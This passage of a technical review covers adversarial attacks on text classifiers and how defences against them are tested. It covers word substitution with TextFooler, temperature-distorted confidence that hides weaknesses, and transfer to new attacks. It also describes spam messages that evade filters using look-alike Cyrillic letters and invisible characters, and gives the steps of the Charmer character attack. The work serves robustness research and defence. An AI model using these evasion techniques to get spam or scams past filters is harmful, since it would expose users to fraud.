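In one of the paper's examples, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine, but only after 407 edits. If the search had stopped after 128 steps, this attack would have counted as a failure.

That many edits would be unacceptable in most tests of a classifier, because they could change the correct label. But a tester can raise the limit on queries without raising the limit on changed words.

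### Distorted confidence scores

Most of the attacks described so far follow the classifier's probabilities. The classifier first computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores with the formula

p(label) = exp(score/T) / the sum of exp(score/T) over all labels,

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Changing T never changes which label has the highest probability, so the predictions stay the same. But a very low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. This is what a temperature of 0.01 would do to the film review from the first section:

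| Text | Positive, T = 1 | Positive, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| "Funny" deleted | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| "Warm" deleted | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "Cordial and comical" | 0.41 | 0.00 |

After a deletion, the probability of "positive" is so close to 1 that ordinary computer precision rounds it to exactly 1. TextFooler then computes an importance of zero for every word, so it has no basis for choosing which word to change first. The adversarial example still flips the label, but the attack has lost the signal that led to it.

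Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a trained DeBERTa classifier. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on film reviews and from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, although it would still have given every text the same label as before. TextFooler's word rankings for the two versions of the film review classifier had an average correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

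Developers can cause this problem by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted a training method called DDi-AT from image classification, and it seemed to make the classifier three times as robust. They traced the effect to a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each update. Gradients normally shrink as a model becomes confident, so the rescaling probably keeps pushing the raw scores apart. The model's average confidence was 99.97% with this step and 97.2% with a common alternative that shortens only very long gradients. Adding the step to ordinary training also produced extreme confidence.

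The remedy is to recalibrate the model before attacking it. The tester takes unaltered texts with known labels and finds the temperature that makes those labels most likely. The tester then attacks a copy of the model set to this temperature and submits the resulting texts to the original model. Texts that fool the copy also fool the original, because the temperature doesn't affect the label the model predicts.

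The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews, in percent:

| Model | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| ASCC with rescaled gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 |
| High-temperature training with rescaled gradients | 56.6 | 26.8 |

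Recalibration made no difference to ASCC or FreeLB when Raina and colleagues trained them without rescaling, so adversarial training doesn't always distort confidence.

Too little confidence can also obstruct an attack, and simple recalibration may not remove this obstacle. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until every probability was close to 50%, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 32.2%, and recalibration lowered it only to 31.5%. They then searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 22.0%, but this search is slower because it runs the attack at each temperature.

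The last row of the table shows the defence that Raina and colleagues propose. They set the temperature to 200 during training, which brings the probabilities closer together, so reducing the loss requires raw scores that are further apart. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared after recalibration, but accuracy under attack was still 8 points higher than with rescaled gradients alone. Clean accuracy fell by one point. The method failed on AG News, where raising the training temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

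Defences that count votes can obstruct attacks in a similar way. SAFER and RanMASK classify many random copies of a text, and if nearly all the copies get the same label, changing one word barely moves the vote. Li and colleagues compared voting with averaging the copies' raw scores. These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler on AG News, in percent:

| Defence | Voting | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
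| SAFER | 78.6 | 31.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 68.6 | 21.5 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 47.9 | 37.9 |

When scores were averaged, hiding 5% of the words was hardly better than no defence, which gave 19.1%. Voting may also hinder real attackers, but Li and colleagues knew of no effective attack on voting systems, so they recommend averaging when testing a defence. A tester could also attack the averaged version and then run the altered texts through the voting version.

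### The same rules for every defence

Papers on defences have used attacks with different synonym sources, query budgets and limits on changed words, so their results are hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences of BERT under one set of rules, on 1,000 texts each from AG News and IMDB:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
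- Each word has at most 50 substitutes. Beyond this number, accuracy under attack hardly fell any further.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in a film review.
- The query budget is 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news article and 10,400 for an average review.

They also gave the defenders a different synonym list from the attackers'. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT, and TextBugger, which can also misspell words. The table gives clean accuracy and the average accuracy under the three attacks for some of the defences, in percent:

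| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 23.3 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial examples added to the data | 94.4 | 41.6 | 91.9 | 14.2 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 36.1 | 93.0 | 24.7 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 | 33.1 | 90.4 | 27.2 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 32.6 | 87.8 | 14.8 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 37.4 | 91.5 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 44.1 | 92.3 | 25.3 |
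| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 49.7 | 93.2 | 42.7 |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, came first in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK reached 49.5% and FreeLB++ 41.8%.

ASCC and the Dirichlet method had looked strong when attacker and defender shared a synonym list, but in this ranking both did worse on AG News than plain FreeLB, which uses no such list.

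Much of the difference came from the synonym list. When the defences could not use the attackers' synonyms, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell by 16 points for the Dirichlet method, 15 for SAFER and 11 for ASCC. The separate lists still overlapped considerably, so accuracy might fall further against a completely unfamiliar list.

The benchmark covers only attacks that change one word at a time without going back. Li and colleagues left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks because both were slow and did poorly within the query budget. The ranking could change if these attacks were included and the budget were larger.

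### A leaderboard without recalibration

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets. Two contain film reviews, two test commonsense reasoning, one tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and one tests whether one sentence follows from another. They included only defences that need no synonym list and work with any network, and they used the full test sets.

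They report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate, the average number of queries and the "performance drop rate", which is the same as the attack success rate.

These are DeBERTa's accuracies under TextFooler, in percent:

| Training | SST-2 | Short film reviews | Same meaning | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| Projected gradient | 8.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 43.3 |
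| FreeLB | 10.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 47.0 |
| Label smoothing | 22.2 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 48.6 |
| High temperature | 55.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| TTSO++ | 56.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.0 |

Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 1. The high-temperature method is Raina and colleagues' defence with a temperature of 10. TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's variant, which sets the temperature for each text to

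T = 10 + 0.5 · H,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. With two labels, H is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35. It is therefore unsurprising that the two methods scored almost the same. Both are also cheap, taking about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, while projected gradient training took 4 to 10 times as long.

However, these two methods' large lead is probably mostly an illusion. Wang and Lin ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings, which don't recalibrate the model. Raina and colleagues had tested DeBERTa on the same film reviews, also with a training temperature of 10, and measured 23.2% accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration. Wang and Lin report 47.8% without recalibration, even though their undefended model did worse than Raina and colleagues' (9.9% compared with 17.8%). The two teams' training differed in other ways, so only rerunning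 the benchmark with recalibration would settle the question. Label smoothing also changes the model's confidence, so it should get the same check.

The lead was much smaller on commonsense questions. On one of these datasets, TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 58.0% to 63.0%.

### Tests in which the label should change

All these tests reward a classifier for keeping its answer, so they can't detect one that ignores the word "not". *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) includes changes that should alter the label as well as changes that shouldn't. The researchers used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small modification, from misspellings to negation and dialect. For the classification tasks, crowdworkers checked whether each modification was correct and fluent. Workers then labelled the altered texts without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped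 unclear cases. This left about 100 texts for each kind of modification in each task.

The score, called unrobustness, is

U = 100 × the average of |m − o|,

where o is 1 if the model labels the original correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and m is the same for the modified text. Suppose a classifier labels "The film is a warm and funny surprise" positive. If it also labels "The film is not a warm and funny surprise" positive, then o is 1, m is 0 and the pair adds to U. If it switches to negative, the pair adds nothing. A pair also adds nothing if the model gets both texts wrong, so U is informative only alongside accuracy.

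Negation changed the correct label of 53% of the sentiment texts. The table shows U for sentiment, and a lower U is better. The last column gives the average across eight models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

| Modification | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 19.1 |
| Added opinion words | 19.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
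| Active to passive | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Singaporean English | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Replaced words or phrases | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Misspelling | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The newer models handled misspellings almost perfectly but still had trouble with negation. However, each test had about 100 texts, so small differences between models mean little. For example, the confidence interval for GPT-5 on negation runs from 10.5 to 25.4, which includes BERT's score.

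The hardest changes varied with the task. When models had to find names in a text, negation mattered much less than replacing familiar names and places with ones from less represented regions. GPT-5 had a worse average than BERT on this task (9.3 compared with 7.4), although it did better on sentiment. Telling GPT-5 how a text had changed did not consistently improve its results.

FLUKE doesn't search for the most harmful change, so a low score doesn't mean that a model can resist an attack. BERT scored only 4.0 for misspellings, but in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, one misspelling chosen by an attack roughly halved its accuracy on film reviews.

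### A short protocol

1. Attack the finished system afresh, including any program that cleans the input. Run old adversarial examples too, and investigate if they do more damage than the fresh attack.
2. Use several families of attack, such as synonyms, words suggested by a language model, and misspellings. Don't give the defence the attacker's synonym list. Count a text as correct only if it survives every attack: if two attacks each leave 50% accuracy, the combined figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.
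3. Increase the query budget until accuracy under attack stops falling, and report the results at each budget. Keep the limits on changed words and similarity the same for every defence.
4. Recalibrate the model before the attack, and average the scores of systems that vote. Check every successful text on the original system.
5. Report clean accuracy beside accuracy under attack, on the same texts.
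6. Ask people to label a sample of the successful adversarial examples without showing them the original labels, since attacks often change the meaning. Add texts whose correct label has changed, and check that the classifier changes its answer.

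## Whether defences hold against new word-substitution attacks

A defender can't choose which attack an adversary will use. Robustness transfers if a defence built on one attack also protects against an attack its developers did not use. The new attacks considered here still replace words, but they take the replacements from another source, follow looser rules or search differently.

### A2T against four other attacks

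A2T trains a classifier on swaps between close neighbours in synonym embeddings. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* tested the resulting BERT models against four attacks that had played no part in the training. The table shows attack success rates in percent, for ordinary training and then for A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
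| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

The new attacks became less successful in 15 of 16 cases, but the drop was large mainly on IMDB. On the other three datasets, the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE fell by at most about five points, and TextFooler's rose by two on Yelp. Each test used 1,000 texts, so a two-point change could be due to chance.

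Yoo and Qi were surprised by the results for PWWS and PSO, which take their words from WordNet and HowNet instead of embeddings. But the PSO result may be partly due to the limit of 5,000 queries per text that Yoo and Qi set for these attacks. An earlier comparison found that particle swarm search used about 20,000 queries on an average Yelp review, so A2T may have slowed PSO down without removing the adversarial examples it would have found with more queries.

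The table also lacks a control for extra training data. Yoo and Qi did run such a control, using a version of their attack that takes its replacements from BERT. On IMDB, A2T lowered that attack's success rate from 76.6% to 61.7%, while SSMBA, which generates extra training texts without attacking the model, lowered it to 59.6%. Some of A2T's transfer may therefore come simply from training on more varied text.

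As with A2T's own attack, reusing old adversarial examples would have given a much better impression. The model trained on IMDB correctly labelled 93.96% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model. Those examples had fooled the ordinary model on 85.0% of reviews, so they would fool the new one on about 5% (6.04% of 85.0%). A fresh TextFooler attack succeeded on 66.0%. The same conversion for the other attacks gives these rough figures, in percent of reviews:

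| Attack on IMDB | Ordinary model | A2T, old examples | A2T, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 5.1 | 66.0 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 9.5 | 70.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 13.1 | 46.7 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 5.7 | 16.5 |

### Where the replacements come from

A defence may transfer best to attacks that use the same replacement words. The two versions of A2T allow a fairly direct test of this, because they share a search method and most of their rules but take their words from different sources. On SNLI, training with synonym embeddings cut the embedding attack's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but the BERT-based attack's rate only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training with BERT's suggestions cut the BERT-based attack's rate to 37.1%, but the embedding attack's only to 47.2%.

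The guess is less accurate for the published attacks. BAE also uses BERT's suggestions, and the BERT-based version of A2T protected against it better than the standard version in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. But the standard version gave better protection against TextFooler, which uses the same kind of embeddings, in only four of the eight.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast with ATINTER, which rewrites a text before BERT classifies it. They trained the rewriter on TextFooler's examples alone. These are the percentages of correctly classified texts that survived each attack, without and with the rewriter:

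| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.8 → 24.0 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 33.9 → 34.2 |
| Short film reviews | 10.7 → 21.1 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 38.4 → 38.6 |
| MNLI | 1.1 → 16.1 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 19.3 → 20.4 |
| AG News | 18.2 → 73.0 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 87.3 |

About half or more of the benefit carried over to PWWS on three of the datasets, but almost none carried over to BAE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because BAE gets its words from a language model, but they did not test this explanation separately. BAE also tends to change the meaning of the text, which may contribute. A rewriter can't tell that a fluent sentence such as "The film is a warm and funny disappointment" was originally positive, so even a good defence can't undo all of BAE's successful attacks.

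SemRoDe, which trains BERT to represent clean and attacked texts alike, is a counterexample to the guess. Formento and colleagues trained it on four attacks in turn and tested each model against all four. BERT-Attack takes its words from BERT, and TextBugger takes them here from GloVe, a set of embeddings that doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms. The table gives accuracy under attack on short film reviews, in percent:

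| Attack used in training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| PWWS | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| TextBugger | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

The choice of attack used to generate the training examples made almost no difference. Each test used 500 reviews, so the small differences within a column mean little.

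The four sources rarely list the same replacements. For each word, Formento and colleagues measured the overlap between two sources by dividing the number of shared replacements by the number of distinct replacements across both lists. If one source lists "amusing", "hilarious" and "comical" for "funny", and the other lists "amusing", "odd" and "strange", they share one word out of five, or 20%. The average overlap ranged from 1.6% between TextFooler's embeddings and WordNet to 10.4% between TextFooler's embeddings and GloVe. This measure can understate the overlap when one list is much longer. For example, a list of 50 words that contains all five of another source's synonyms scores only 10%.

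Formento and colleagues think SemRoDe transfers to new attacks because word-level attacks all push texts into similar regions of the model's internal representations, whatever words they use. They inferred this from their measurements of accuracy and of how much these regions overlap.

Other training methods in the same experiments depended more on the source. These are BERT's accuracies on AG News, in percent:

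| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.4 | 56.2 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| A2T | 41.6 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| TextFooler examples, ordinary loss | 58.4 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
| TextFooler examples, SemRoDe | 69.4 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |

A2T gained 11 points against TextFooler, which uses the same embeddings as A2T, and hardly anything against the other attacks. Training on TextFooler's examples with an ordinary loss gained 28 points against TextFooler and 10 to 15 points against the others.

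SemRoDe had one clear failure on AG News. When Formento and colleagues used it to train BERT with PWWS examples, the model's accuracy under PWWS fell from 56.2% to 45.0%. The overlap between word lists can't explain the drop, since the training and test attacks were the same. The same method worked with RoBERTa, and they ran each experiment only once, so the BERT run may have gone wrong.

### The choice of training attack under FLAT

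FLAT gives every word an importance score and trains the model to score a word and its replacement alike. Chen and Ji argue that this should help against unfamiliar attacks, because a score applies wherever the word appears. They trained models on TextFooler's examples from SST-2 and then ran six other attacks. These are the results for BERT, as accuracy under attack in percent:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | FLAT |
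|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (used in training) | 4.7 | 5.6 | 12.4 |
| PWWS | 11.7 | 13.0 | 15.9 |
| Genetic | 32.2 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Improved genetic | 9.7 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| PSO | 6.3 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| CLARE | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| BAE | 35.3 | 36.7 | 37.6 |

FLAT gained about 8 points against TextFooler and between 2 and 6 against each of the other attacks, but the model still mislabelled most sentences under every attack.

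Chen and Ji also trained separate models on PWWS examples, so their results show whether it helps to train on the attack that will later appear in the test. The next table gives accuracy under PWWS on SST-2:

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training on PWWS | Adversarial training on TextFooler | FLAT on PWWS | FLAT on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11.6 | 18.7 | 15.4 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
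| CNN | 8.3 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 14.8 | 42.6 |
| BERT | 11.7 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| DeBERTa | 14.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 23.2 | 21.8 |

With ordinary adversarial training, examples from PWWS itself protected three of the four networks better than TextFooler's examples did. With FLAT, TextFooler's examples did as well or better for three of the four. The CNN's 42.6% is so far from the other results that it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, but the rest agree with SemRoDe. A method that changes how the model represents or weighs words seems to depend less on which attack supplied its examples.

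### Stricter rules in training than in the attack

A2T failed against TextFooler on short film reviews. The source of replacement words can't explain this, because A2T's own attack uses the same kind of embeddings as TextFooler. However, A2T's attack has much stricter rules, including fewer neighbours per word and a limit of 10% on changed words. Against an undefended BERT, it succeeded on 20.9% of the short reviews, compared with 91.6% for TextFooler, so A2T's training examples represented only a small part of what TextFooler can do.

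A2T's limit on changed words may help explain the difference between datasets. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews and 17% in short reviews, so many of its attacks on IMDB would have stayed within that limit. In a 20-word review, the limit allows two changes, while TextFooler's average rate would mean more than three. Yoo and Qi did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the results on Yelp, where the reviews are also long.

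Formento and colleagues varied the number of replacements directly. They trained SemRoDe on TextFooler with 50 candidates per word, then gave the attacker shorter or longer lists:

| Candidates per word | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, SemRoDe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 33.8 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 32.6 |
| 150 | 12.0 | 32.6 |

Doubling the list to 100 lowered accuracy by about seven points for the defended model and about two for the undefended one, whose accuracy was already low. The defence still kept most of its effect. Relaxing the rule on sentence similarity hardly changed either model's accuracy.

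A defender could loosen the training attack to match TextFooler, but this would add more mislabelled examples to the training data. Some TextFooler successes are also not worth preventing, because the substitutions change the text's meaning. Testing against both TextFooler and the stricter version by Morris and colleagues helps to separate these failures from failures on valid examples. *RTD-Guard*, a detector from 2026, uses both in its evaluation, along with PWWS and BAE.

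### Long and short texts

A2T transferred best on IMDB, the dataset with the longest texts. Longer texts also make a classifier easier to attack because the attacker has more words to choose from. Chen and Ji suspect this is why most of their undefended models did worst on IMDB. If so, a long review might contain many weak points that several attacks exploit, and training could remove some of them at once. This is a guess, and the Yelp results for TextFooler, PWWS and BAE again count against it.

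In the experiments with SemRoDe and ATINTER, defences transferred better to new attacks on news articles than on short film reviews. Training BERT on TextFooler's examples with an ordinary loss raised accuracy under PWWS by 15 points on news but only 4.6 on film reviews. AG News articles are longer, but they are also classified by topic, which depends less on single words than sentiment does. None of these experiments varied text length within one task, so they can't separate the two effects.

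### A different search

Most of the attacks in these tests start by ranking words by importance, and they tend to target similar words. A model could therefore become robust to changes in the words that attacks usually choose first but remain vulnerable to changes in other words.

Formento and colleagues tested this by keeping TextFooler's replacements and changing the search. SemRoDe's training examples came from a search that ranks the words once and then works down the list. Plain greedy search instead compares changes at every position before making each one, and beam search keeps several altered texts at each step. The table shows accuracy under attack on short film reviews, in percent:

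| Search | No defence | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked words, as in training | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Beam search | 15.6 | 28.2 |
| Plain greedy search | 10.2 | 27.4 |

SemRoDe's advantage over no defence shrank from about 25 points to 13 when the attack used beam search and to 17 when it used plain greedy search. Changing the search method therefore reduced the advantage more than changing the source of substitute words did. Formento and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the order in which the training attack replaces words, and they recommend using more varied searches to generate examples.

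SemRoDe also raised accuracy against an attacker who used gradients to choose the substitutions, from 55.6% to 67.6%. Ordinary adversarial training on TextFooler's examples reached 58.6%.

FLAT's results give less support to the idea that a shared ranking matters. Its gains against the two genetic attacks and PSO, which evolve a population of texts instead of working down a ranked list, were similar to its gains against PWWS.

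### From single words to several

SP-Defense trains a classifier on sentences with one changed word. Xu and colleagues tested it against TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which can change several words. Across four datasets and two models, BERT and DistilBERT, the attacks became less successful in 20 of 24 cases. Successful attacks that needed only one changed word became much less common, as one would expect from the training. The count of 20 doesn't show how large the improvements were, and the 24 cases are not independent because each defended model faced all three attacks.

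Xu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using SP-Attack against models trained with A2T. SP-Attack inserts words that may not be synonyms of anything in the sentence, so A2T training doesn't directly prepare a model for it. A2T still lowered the attack's success rate against BERT by an average of 15.4 points over the four datasets, compared with 30.4 points for SP-Defense and 8.2 for training with random replacements. On SST-2, A2T did almost as well as SP-Defense, with attack success rates of 69.5% and 68.8% respectively. For DistilBERT, A2T lowered the success rate by an average of only 4.7 points, because it made the film review classifier considerably more vulnerable.

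### Recent papers and newer models

Recent work gives only partial evidence about newer models. Xu and colleagues' 2025 results are for BERT and DistilBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019. *destroR*, also from 2025, trained five Bangla and multilingual models, most of them newer than BERT. Training on the union of all its attack families made every attack less successful, including TextFooler and BAE. If the union includes examples from those two, as the name suggests, the result shows that broad training helps, but not that the defence transfers to a new attack.

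*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, although it covers models that score texts instead of assigning fixed labels. One of its attacks takes replacement words from ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, while its training methods use other kinds of change. The paper concludes that current adversarial training often fails to generalise across attacks, which agrees with the weaker results for A2T, but this conclusion covers more than word substitution.

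The attacks are also old. Wang and colleagues tested their 2025 defence on TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, explaining that the TextAttack library has limited support for methods after 2021. Bouri and Saoud used PWWS, TextFooler, PSO and the genetic attack, which at least draw on three different sources of words. Developers have known these attacks for years and can adjust a defence until it does well against them, even without training on examples from them. An attack that appeared after the defence was finished would be a harder test.

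## Whether defences hold against other kinds of text change

Besides replacing words, an attacker may fool a classifier with misspellings, letters from another alphabet, a pasted sentence or a completely new text. Training on word substitutions may not prepare the classifier for any of these. Spam filters face all of them, because spammers choose their own wording and can keep trying new versions.

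### Two attacks in training, seven in the test

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT to detect spam using 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on unaltered messages. They then altered spam messages in nine ways. Six of the changes were visible, such as a deleted letter or a space inside a word. The visible changes affected only common spam keywords and left links and phone numbers intact, because scams depend on them.

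The other three changes were hard or impossible to see. One inserted invisible characters, and another used control characters that reverse the order in which a phone displays the text. The third replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. In the film review, an attacker could replace the Latin "a" in "warm" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A computer stores the two letters as different characters, so the classifier would no longer receive the word "warm".

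To measure transfer, Salman and colleagues trained one version of BERT on only two of the attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. They compared it with a version trained on all the attacks. The table shows the percentage of altered spam messages that each version caught:

| Change | Ordinary training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (one of the two) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
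| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Spaces inside words | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Similar symbols, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced words | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

On the five visible changes it was not trained on, the second version came within 2.3 points of the version trained on everything and was slightly ahead on two. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because BERT with ordinary training already caught 94% to 97% of these messages.

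Look-alike letters left far more room for improvement. Training on the two other attacks raised the share of messages caught from 41.3% to 79.7%, about two thirds of the improvement from training on all the attacks. That still left it 19.8 points behind training on all the attacks, and a spammer who knew about this gap would use look-alike letters in every message. Salman and colleagues attribute the gap to the change of alphabet, since the attacks used in training leave the message's original Latin letters unchanged or add more.

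They also checked whether the hidden changes remain after a message is delivered, by sending ten messages of each kind from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the control characters that reverse the display order did not, so that attack is not a practical threat by this route.

Three spam-filtering phone apps showed the same weakness. They caught between 78.5% and 89.6% of unaltered spam messages, but only 40% to 43% of those with look-alike letters.

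### Voting among different models

A message that fools one model may not fool another. Earlier research that Salman and colleagues cite found that this depends most on how each model splits text into units. They therefore combined three quite different models: the BERT trained on two attacks, an LSTM, and fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. They tried three voting rules:

- The minority rule labels a message spam if at least one model votes for spam.
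- The majority rule requires two of the three votes.
- The consensus rule requires all three.

These are the percentages of spam messages caught:

| Rule | Unaltered | Spaces inside words | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 99.7 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 88.6 |
| Majority | 99.2 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 48.6 |
| Consensus | 92.3 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 20.6 |

A spammer has to fool all three models under the minority rule, but only two under the majority rule. The majority rule caught far fewer messages with look-alike letters than BERT did alone, because the two weaker models could outvote BERT.

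The three models often missed the same messages. Used alone, fastText caught 33.4% of the messages with look-alike letters, the LSTM 72.4% and BERT 79.7%. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed 0.666 × 0.276 × 0.203 = 3.7% of the messages, and the minority rule would have caught 96.3% instead of the 88.6% it did catch.

Even that figure may be too high against a determined attacker. Salman and colleagues tested the combination on altered messages they had already generated, and did not run an adaptive attack that searches for messages that fool all three models together.

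### False alarms when spam is rare

The minority rule has a cost: a legitimate message ends up in the spam folder if any one of the models makes a mistake. How much this matters depends on how common spam is. Let t be the share of spam that a filter catches, f the share of legitimate messages it flags by mistake, and π the share of all messages that are spam. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, is

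precision = t · π / (t · π + f · (1 − π)).

BERT trained on all the attacks caught 98.66% of unaltered spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. If it filtered 10,000 messages, 5% of them spam, it would catch about 493 of the 500 spam messages and wrongly flag about 78 of the 9,500 legitimate ones. Its precision would be about 86%, meaning that about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate. If half of the messages were spam, its precision would be about 99%.

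The three-model combination with the minority rule caught 99.48% of unaltered spam but wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages. In the same 10,000 messages, it catches about 497 spam messages and flags 279 legitimate ones, which lowers precision to 64%. That is four more spam messages caught than with BERT alone, but 201 more false alarms. The combination is therefore worthwhile only if many spammers use alterations that BERT misses.

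Adding more models makes the problem worse. A seven-model combination with an ordinarily trained BERT wrongly flagged 11.36% of legitimate messages under the minority rule. If 5% of messages were spam, fewer than a third of those it flagged would be spam.

Salman and colleagues cite two spam rates, 13.4% in an older collection and a recent estimate of 35% worldwide. They recommend the majority or consensus rule for channels that carry bank alerts and one-time passwords, where losing a legitimate message can lock someone out of an account. But those are the rules that look-alike letters defeat most easily, so an operator that follows this advice would need another defence against such letters.

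### Between letters and words

The SMS experiment mostly tested transfer from one change of characters to another. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested transfer between characters and words in both directions. For the character side they built an attack called Charmer, which works as follows:

1. Put a space at each position in the text, one position at a time, and record how much the classifier's loss rises.
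2. Keep the 20 positions where it rises most.
3. At each of these, try every available character, as well as deleting the character already there, and keep the most damaging version of the text.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat the whole process on the new version, usually up to ten times.

Charmer fooled BERT on every correctly classified SST-2 sentence, with an average of 1.5 character edits. TextFooler, which replaces words, succeeded on 95.2%, and its replacements amounted to about 17 character edits per sentence.

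Abad Rocamora and colleagues then trained BERT against each kind of attack. For characters they used Charmer with a single edit. For words they used TextGrad, a gradient-guided attack that replaces words or parts of words. The table gives averages over five training runs, in percent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of Charmer, one edit | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 64.0 | 95.2 |
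| Against character edits | 87.2 | 20.3 | 95.2 |
| Against word replacements | 80.9 | 67.3 | 71.4 |

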